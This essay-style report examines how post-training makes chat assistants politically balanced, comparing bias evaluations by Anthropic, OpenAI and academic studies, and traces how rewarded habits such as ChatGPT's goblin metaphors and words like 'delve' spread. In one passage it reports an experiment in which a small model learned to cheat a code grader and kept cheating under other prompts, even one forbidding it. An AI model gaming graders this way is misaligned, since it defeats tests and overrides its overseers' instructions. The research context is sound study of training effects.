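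Tam ranked the features by how much they helped predict a tweet's party, read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each top feature, and picked out five features with a recognisable political theme. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, for example, and another to support for progressive legislation. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero on all 84 openings in the assistant.

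That zero is partly a result of the method. The autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can be weakly present and still count as absent. The five features also explain little of the base model's partisanship. The anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation opening. A feature for social-justice advocacy was active on six openings, three of which were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. Neither feature was active on the openings about Medicare for All or Trump's presidency, where the base model wrote its attacks.

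Choosing features by hand could also miss others that represent political content. Tam partly answers this objection with the finding that only one of the 20 features most useful for predicting party was active in the assistant. The assistant also had far fewer active features overall, 244 across the 84 openings compared with the base model's 706. That could be a real effect of post-training, or the repeated chat marker could again be the cause.

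The assistant's average score of 0.169 was on the Republican side, although Tam saw no such lean in its text. About a fifth of that score came from one autoencoder feature related to lists, which contributed more than any other feature on every opening except the steak one. The tweets that activated it most strongly had little in common politically, with subjects ranging from fentanyl to civil rights, but they shared a layout of numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets Tam examined. Tam's explanation is that post-training promotes a formal, structured style, which happened to be more common among Republicans in the tweets.

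This plausibly explains how a habit of layout could look like a political leaning. But the steak answer also had a numbered list, so it's odd that steak was the exception if the feature only anticipated lists. Most of the remaining offset, 0.114, comes from the constant $b$, which Tam says reflects where congressional tweets fall on the scale. However, the average tweet must score between −0.086 and 0.080, so that part of the offset needs another explanation.

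### What happened when Tam pushed on the features

To test whether the features affect the text, Tam added their directions to the activations as each model wrote. The test used 12 openings and six directions (two political features, three style features and the probe's own direction) at several strengths, producing 360 outputs per model.

In the printed examples, the base model continued the opening on DEI programmes with "a joke" when the anti-Biden feature was turned up, and called the programmes a moral imperative when the progressive feature was turned up. The assistant described the programmes' aims in both cases, and its framing changed only slightly. It still didn't take a side under the strongest push along the anti-Biden feature, which raised the partisan score by 1.46, more than three times the full range of the assistant's scores on the 84 openings.

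Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output. The probe's results are good evidence that the assistant still represents party. The evidence that this structure came from the base model is more indirect. Features learned from the assistant also changed the base model's text in the expected political direction, which suggests that the two models share at least some of them. Tam also notes that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models, but that follows from the arithmetic, because adding the same vector to any activation changes its score by the same amount.

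In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam intervened on the full partisan direction instead of single features, and the same assistant's answers changed sides on some issues. "Severed" is therefore too strong a word for the direction as a whole, and Tam calls the assistant's neutrality fragile.

The outputs in that earlier paper look different from the chat replies. Even with the partisan component removed, the assistant continued "Medicare for All would" by calling it "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and it gave another answer a newspaper byline. Prompting with bare text instead of the chat format would explain this, although the intervention may also have disrupted the model. If the format is the reason, the assistant's neutrality depends partly on being in a conversation. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024, and other developers' training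 may have affected their models differently.

### Why questionnaires find a lean

Many researchers have found that chat models lean left, which seems to contradict Tam's neutral answers. They have often used questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports that Rozado and colleagues gave ChatGPT 15 political tests, and that it scored as left-leaning on 14 of the 15.

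Tam points out that a model that must agree or disagree with more regulation of corporations can't reply that there are arguments on both sides. If it gives "agree" a probability of 55 per cent and "disagree" 45, and always picks the more likely answer, it will agree every time. A few dozen statements like that will make it look strongly partisan. When asked an open question, the same model can set out both cases, and the ten-point difference may never show. Tam therefore suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of the forced-choice format.

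There are good reasons to distrust the questionnaires. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the prompts or fine-tuning a model could change its score significantly. Fine-tuning on politically neutral text shifted scores no differently from fine-tuning on political text. Reading neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, wouldn't change a person's politics, so the scores may not measure anything like a person's political views.

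But the lean also appears in less restrictive tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-play, and seven leaned left. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for their stance on real politicians' posts. Some questions were open-ended, and others were multiple-choice with "neutral" and "not sure" as options. Most models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. The posts weren't matched for tone, and the models often objected to partisan accusations, so they could have been reacting partly to how the posts were written.

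The training data is also a plausible source of the lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all of them. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data and 6.3 to one in Olmo 3's SFT data. They also gave models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions to reduce the influence of any one wording, and found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions.

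Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. This doesn't show that each model learned its stances from its own data, because the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model that matched one would match them all. Still, a political lean that persists across 72 wordings and is present before post-training is unlikely to result only from how researchers phrase their questions.

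One model can produce both kinds of result, because forced choices show which side it picks when it has to, while open prompts show whether it takes a side when it is free not to. Post-training seems to have changed Llama 3.1's open answers much more than its forced choices. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared the base and assistant versions on political yes-or-no questions. The base model didn't answer yes or no until the researchers gave it examples to follow. With the examples, post-training made only a small or moderate difference on most questions, though it reversed the lean on a few.

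Post-training makes models choose a neutral option more often when one is available. Osman and colleagues report the share of neutral responses to their multiple-choice questions for three pairs of models.

| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

All three models moved in the same direction, so the shift towards neutrality isn't specific to Llama. But when Osman and colleagues asked the models for their own stance, Llama's assistant chose "neutral" only about one time in nine, whereas Tam judged it neutral on all 84 openings. Asking for a stance probably discouraged neutral answers, while Tam's openings contained no specific request.

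### A preference-trained model without reinforcement learning

RLHF may be too simple an explanation for the assistant's neutrality, although the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* says that the tuned versions used it. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the training more exactly, but mainly covers the largest version. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, each consisting of SFT followed by DPO. Many of the SFT answers came from rejection sampling, in which the latest model writes typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the best one for training. Meta also tried reinforcement learning with PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better.

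So reinforcement learning in the strict sense can't explain this assistant's manner. Preferences still can, through both DPO and the reward model's choice of SFT answers. Rejection sampling alone can turn an occasional style into a default. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers to political questions are balanced, and that the reward model always scores a balanced answer above a one-sided one. The best of $n$ answers is then balanced with probability

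$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one answer in five is balanced and the reward model always scores balanced answers higher, the best of 10 answers is balanced 89 per cent of the time, and the best of 30 almost always. Real reward models are less consistent, but repeating the process over several rounds can make up for this.

Developers can also introduce their own preferences at the same point. In later rounds, Meta used system prompts to steer the model's candidate answers towards a desired tone, style or formatting. SFT on the chosen answers can teach a model to write that way by default, without the system prompt.

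Tam compared only the base model and the finished assistant, so the comparison can't show whether the neutrality came from SFT, DPO or both. Tülu 3 8B would allow a closer test because it shares this base model and its developers released a version after each training stage. Running the 84 openings through each version would show at which stage the model stops taking sides.

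## Claude and other assistants: balance as a training target

Assistants give balanced answers partly because their developers train them to. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus".

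### Rewarding a written trait

Anthropic trains Claude for balance partly through character training, a form of reinforcement learning. The company writes traits in the first person and rewards the model for answers that better match them. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss different perspectives on abortion, gun control, immigration and similar subjects without taking sides.

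A reward model trained on ordinary preference data scores balanced answers higher only if raters prefer them. A developer who lists balance as a written trait can train for it regardless of what raters prefer.

Claude.ai's system prompt repeats the rules at the start of every conversation, but businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface (API) don't have to follow them. Anthropic's post doesn't compare Claude with and without character training, so it can't show how much of the balance comes from that training or whether it also extends to non-political subjects.

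Claude was also reluctant to take sides when researchers required a choice. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 refused to give a stance on gun control 83 per cent of the time and on abortion 38 per cent of the time. Refusals fell sharply once the prompt contained any arguments, even an equal number for each side.

### The same request from opposite sides

To measure the result, Anthropic built an automated test called Paired Prompts. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The requests in each pair cover the same topic from opposing political perspectives. They include requests for persuasive essays and funny stories, as well as questions about the evidence.

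Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and gives the other only bullet points would score badly. The second, opposing perspectives, is how often an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a "however" or a counterargument. The third is how often the model refuses. For each measure, the grader produces a probability, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. A score of 95 per cent therefore means 95 per cent of pairs passed, though some may have passed narrowly.

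The table gives the results from November 2025. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic first published a figure of 28 per cent for Sonnet 4.5's acknowledgement of opposing views, then corrected it to 35 per cent eleven days later. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

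Measures of even-handedness and of acknowledging opposing views can diverge because a model can treat two requests alike without adding caveats to either answer. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and another for an essay against it. A model that writes two equally forceful essays with no counterarguments is even-handed but never acknowledges an opposing view. If it adds a paragraph of counterarguments to both, it is still even-handed and also acknowledges the other side. If it adds the paragraph only to the essay in favour, it has treated the two users differently.

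The results also show that how often a model acknowledges opposing views does not determine how even-handed it is. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4 but was far less even-handed. The two Claude models were almost equally even-handed, yet Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views 11 percentage points more often than the other.

Acknowledging opposing views is the measure closest to a balanced answer, but a high score isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay or a funny story probably doesn't want the other side's case in it. An answer to "evaluate the evidence" should include it. Opus 4.1's 46 per cent is an average across both kinds of request, so it doesn't show how many of the caveats were unwanted.

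### How far to trust the grader

Claude graded its own answers as well as its competitors', so Anthropic compared its grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because most pairs passed. At the pass rates in the table, two graders whose verdicts were unrelated would still agree more than 80 per cent of the time.

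The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer contained only the remark that the issue was complex and people saw it differently. Claude graded such pairs as failures for lack of substance. Bakhshi would call such a remark performed hesitancy. Llama's low score depends partly on whether the remark counts as neutral.

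Models used as judges can differ much more than this. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians, using the same written definition of neutrality. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25 per cent of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87 per cent neutral. But all four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, which Grok wrote, than in Wikipedia. A comparison between two sets of text may therefore be reliable even when the percentages depend on which model is the judge.

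### Scores near the ceiling

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. It also says that equal treatment of political viewpoints is a principle in Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 per cent of requests, down from 5.1. Most of the gain came from funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, when Claude had its system prompt, but they show that the model can treat both sides alike without a system prompt telling it to. With the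 prompt, Fable 5.1 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to acknowledge opposing views.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a further slight improvement over Opus 5. By October, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for three of its models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own through two of those models, and a judge from another developer passed between 34 and 36. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 82 to 98 per cent. Scores of 99 per cent leave Paired Prompts little room to distinguish between models.

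### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from a charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
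- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The test is based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which make objectivity the default but leave the user in control. One-sided coverage therefore counts as a fault only when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for a single side, so a persuasive essay without caveats can pass if the user requested one.

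The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Charged questions still drew more biased answers, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard didn't score zero, so no score on the scale clearly marks a neutral answer.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found that 5.75 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that less than about 0.2 per cent of political answers show signs of bias, which is still low.

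### Neutrality as a government requirement

Since July 2025, developers have also had a commercial reason to appear neutral. That month, a White House order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that AI companies responded by tuning their models using various neutrality tests.

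The trade publication The Decoder drew a similar conclusion about Claude in *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. It cited a trait about respecting traditional values and institutions as evidence that Anthropic was adapting to current political demands. But the full trait pairs those values with "more progressive viewpoints", and Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024. Anthropic had also been reporting political-bias results since February 2025, five months before the order. The order can't have started this effort, though it may have strengthened it or encouraged Anthropic to publicise it.

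A government requirement doesn't settle what neutral means, and the government is a party to many of the disputes. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

### What people on each side approve of

Stray and colleagues propose a definition that depends on people instead of a model's verdict. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval that answer $y$ gets from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, written $\mathcal{P}$, if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the most equal approval:

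$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \; |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Equality alone isn't enough, since an answer that both sides despise would also satisfy it.

To test the idea, the researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 contested US issues, many of them politically charged. Five assistants answered each question in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. 7,434 people gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). The last column shows how often each answer was the neutral one by the definition above.

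| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral answer, share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
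| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

People on both sides approved of the balanced answer about 8 per cent less than of an answer written for their own side. Grok's default answers show why the frontier matters, since they were received as evenly as the balanced ones but both sides liked them less.

Claude's default answers did better with liberals, although Claude models released before and after Opus 4.6 scored about 95 per cent for even-handedness on Paired Prompts. The two results are compatible because Paired Prompts compares how a model treats two opposing requests, while Stray and colleagues compare how people with opposing politics receive the same answer. The lean fits earlier research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which users saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers,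 which more users trusted.

Some losses were larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer was balanced instead of on their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

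These results show that people will accept balanced answers, but not that models produce them by default, since GPT 5.4 wrote the rated answers to a fixed plan. Participants were also rating replies to other people's questions, and someone with a decision to make may want more than a survey of opinion. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people with election questions wanted information, but that those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding.

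### The false-balance objection

An answer can please both sides by misrepresenting the evidence, so their approval doesn't show that it is accurate. The usual complaint about false balance is that giving two positions equal space implies they are equally well supported. The complaint also applies to moral questions. An assistant that presented both sides of every dispute in 1850 would have treated slavery as an open question.

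Developers reply that they intend balance only for questions without consensus. Anthropic's rules also require factual accuracy on every topic, and OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where there are several legitimate viewpoints. Stray and colleagues likewise limited their study to disputes about values. They left out factual questions such as "is climate change occurring?" and included questions such as "do you favor carbon taxes?" This pair is useful for testing both the objection and the reply.

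Here is an invented answer to the factual question, in a balanced style:

> Many scientists believe the climate is warming because of human activity. Others question the evidence or point to natural cycles. It's a complex issue on which people disagree.

Each sentence is defensible by itself, but together they would lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the evidence is evenly divided. The objection is correct about this answer, and the developers' reply doesn't justify the answer. Under Anthropic's rules, the answer should be that the climate is warming, mainly because of human emissions.

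The carbon tax is different. An invented balanced answer might be:

> A carbon tax makes polluters pay for harm they cause to others and lets firms find the cheapest way to cut emissions. But it can take a larger share of income from poorer households, and one country's tax may achieve little if others don't follow. Much depends on how you weigh future harm against present costs.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about what the tax would do, but it couldn't settle how much people today should pay to protect people in the future. An answer can therefore present both cases without misrepresenting anything, as long as each factual claim is sound. The case against the tax shouldn't include the false claim that the climate isn't warming.

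The reply is weaker against the moral version of the objection. People can disagree even when one side has much better arguments, as they did about slavery in 1850. Stray and colleagues respond mainly by appealing to consequences. They argue that a view held by many people has already spread, and that a faction excluded from democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. Their argument gives a widely used assistant a reason to describe a bad position fairly, but it doesn't make the position any better.

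"Consensus" also depends on whose views are counted. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, however plausible it is. Under the rule they cite, if an answer has room for $k$ sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population is guaranteed a place. Suppose that 15 per cent of a country denied that the climate was warming. The group would have no guaranteed place in an answer with room for five sides, where the threshold is 20 per cent, but it would have one in an answer with room for ten, where the threshold is 10 per cent, even though the evidence was the same. They expect people to reject misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the facts, but they leave testing this to future research.

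Training could also lead a model to treat the two kinds of question alike. Paired Prompts gives credit for similar strength of evidence on both sides, so a model could lose marks for accurately reporting research that favours one side. Anthropic's trait about not taking sides depends on the topic rather than the question, unlike its rule about consensus. "Does a carbon tax reduce emissions?" is a factual question on a politically divisive topic, so a model that had learned to recognise the topic might balance its answer even where the evidence was clear.

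## ChatGPT's goblins: a rewarded phrase that spread beyond its setting

A habit that a developer rewards in one setting can turn up in others. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant for a small share of conversations.

### Where the goblins appeared

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

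Mentions of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Nerdy's instructions and its users could explain some of that, but not why the word became more common from one release to the next. The system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language, and people who choose such a personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

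### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

Comparing answers to the same task gives stronger evidence than the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses, because it rules out the possibility that Nerdy users asked about different things. Rewards are also known to shape a model's behaviour.

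The comparison doesn't show that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because the reward was supposed to favour playful answers, and those are more likely to mention goblins. The company could have tested this by removing the goblins from the answers and scoring them again, as other researchers did with bold type. Training reinforces a word that often appears in playful answers, so the distinction hardly matters there. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because a model trained only to avoid goblins may express the same playfulness by mentioning other creatures, such as trolls.

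The 76.2 per cent is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The figure could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the larger sample would be far more convincing.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked creature mentions during training, with and without that prompt, to see whether the habit was spreading. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, using invented figures, if goblins went from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 4 in 100, they might have gone from 1 in 8,000 other answers to 4 in 8,000. The second rise is tiny in absolute terms, but 97.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses came from settings other than Nerdy.

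We would expect equal proportional rises if training had made the word more likely everywhere and the Nerdy prompt still multiplied its probability by the same factor. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when the prompt called for nerdiness, the rate without that prompt would have stayed flat.

Something else in the same training could also have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI didn't publish one. It also didn't publish how common the word was initially, how the reward worked or why it favoured creatures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the reward had to be to produce the habit.

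Experiments on open models partly fill the gap. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small assistants on answers that always included the word "goblin". They used the same system prompt in all of a given model's training examples, then counted uses of the word under that prompt and under others. The table shows the results when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The second and fourth rows include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing how it answers when there is no system prompt.

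| Model and training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

So a habit learned under a generic prompt spread widely, and the penalty nearly confined it. But when the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, where its rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the others. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits generally spread less when the training prompt moved the model's activations further from their default state. By that rule, the Nerdy reward should have affected mainly Nerdy answers.

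The difference may lie in the training method, since those models learned by SFT and ChatGPT learned the habit through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement-learning experiment, in which Qwen3 4B wrote programs for a grader that it could cheat. After training under a single prompt, the model cheated in 50 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 42 to 55 per cent under three others, even though one of them forbade it. The result supports OpenAI's view that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning doesn't reliably stay in the condition that produced it, although cheating isn't a style and earns a much larger reward than a metaphor does.

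### From answers back to training data

OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers then use some of those answers as SFT examples, and the model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins.

Reusing a model's answers for SFT strengthens a habit if too many of them come from the setting that rewarded it. SFT pulls a model towards the proportions in its examples, so training on a representative sample of ChatGPT's ordinary answers would leave goblins about as common as before. Suppose that 4 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.05 per cent of other answers mention a goblin. If a tenth of the SFT examples were Nerdy answers with the Nerdy prompt removed, about 0.45 per cent of all examples would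 mention one, nearly nine times the rate in non-Nerdy answers.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, but it didn't publish what share of the data they made up or say whether the examples still included their original prompts. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. That fits the loop, but it doesn't show how much the SFT data contributed compared with the reward.

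### Three fixes and a late start

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This only stopped people from using the prompt that produced most of the mentions. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured them and filtered out data containing creature words. Its search had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Making both changes together was sensible, but if a later model stops mentioning goblins, it will be unclear which one worked.

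GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI employees noticed the creatures as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The public saw this instruction before OpenAI explained the habit. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who preferred the goblins.

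### "Delve" and other overused words

Researchers have had more trouble finding the source of ordinary words that assistants overuse. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. It was one of 21 words that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did. These words weren't unusually common in the older abstracts, news and encyclopedia text they checked, so pretraining data seemed an unlikely cause. Their first rating experiment was inconclusive, partly because raters disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", which they may have learned to associate with AI. Juzek and Ward also point out that future models will be trained on current text, which would make the scientific literature part of a slower version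 of the goblin loop.

They tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), by having the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The assistant used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model and "underscore" about 29 times as often. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one abstract contained more of the assistant's overused words. The raters, mostly from Africa because developers often recruit raters in the Global South, chose that abstract 52.4 per cent of the time.

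Juzek and Ward conclude that preference training probably turned a slight taste among raters into overuse. Their evidence for that taste is weaker than it looks. A simple test on 4,039 ratings found it significant, but the regression that allowed for differences between raters and between pairs compared the preference rate with zero. It should have compared it with 50 per cent, the rate that would show no preference. The paper's figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about 49.3 to 55.5 per cent, which includes 50 per cent.

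Even if the preference is real, it seems too weak to explain the overuse by itself. With β at 0.1, the closed-form solution for RLHF would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only about 2.6. When that version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, raters chose it 46.6 per cent of the time. SFT, repeated rounds of training or a reward model that exaggerates small preferences could explain the rest, but the study didn't test any of these.

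Some overused words are hedges, which brings this research closer to habits of tone. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, compared human abstracts with continuations by the base and assistant versions of six models. For each word, they measured the share of 50-word passages containing it in the human text ($H$), the base models' text ($B$) and the assistants' text ($I$). Their score for a change after the base stage is

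$$\min(I-H,\; I-B) - \max(0,\; B-H)$$

A word scores highly if assistants use it more than both humans and base models do. The last term subtracts any overuse already present in the base model.

"Could" scored 0.053 and "potential" 0.056, so both became more common after pretraining. But base models already used "suggest", which often softens a claim in a scientific abstract, in 9.6 percentage points more passages than humans did, and assistants used it in 9.3 points more. Two hedges in the same sentence can therefore come from different stages of training. The method can't separate SFT from preference training, and it covers only scientific English, where "could" is often the right word.

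### Could a whole manner spread the same way?

A reward can favour a manner of writing as well as a word. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models preferred text that resembled the output of particular language models. They measured how likely an answer was under a language model $m$, using its average log-probability per byte, $s_m$, and subtracted the median for nine other models:

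$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p$$

The subtraction is needed because a plain, predictable answer is likely under every model. A high value means the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the other models.

The researchers calculated this for 4,800 answers and ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The average correlation with reward was weak, at about 0.1 in either direction, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some individual models. If both quantities were normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two random answers would also be the more typical of that model about 53 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.1, and about 64 per cent of the time at 0.4.

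Part of this could reflect quality, since a reward model ought to favour answers resembling Qwen's if Qwen writes better answers. Fein and colleagues didn't train assistants with these reward models, so they don't show that the preference affects any assistant's output. But the preference could plausibly spread as the goblins did. An answer that resembles one family's writing has that family's layout, caveats and tone as well as its vocabulary, and rewarding the answer reinforces them all. If a developer reused such answers for SFT, the next model would start with the same style, much as Olmo 3's models learned from answers written by their teacher models.

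The same route can also remove a habit, such as hedging on factual questions. In the same study, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty by removing a single direction from the reward models' activations. They argue that such a simple correction can't work for family style, which is too closely tied to the content of an answer.

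### Why a goblin is easier to remove than a hedge

OpenAI's same-task comparison worked partly because most answers don't mention goblins, which left a clear group to compare against. Hedging is harder to compare, because nearly every long answer contains a hedge, and the few that don't probably differ in other ways too. Lists are easier than hedges, because many answers have none. For balance, a developer would need a person or a model to judge each answer, and judges disagree about what counts as balanced.

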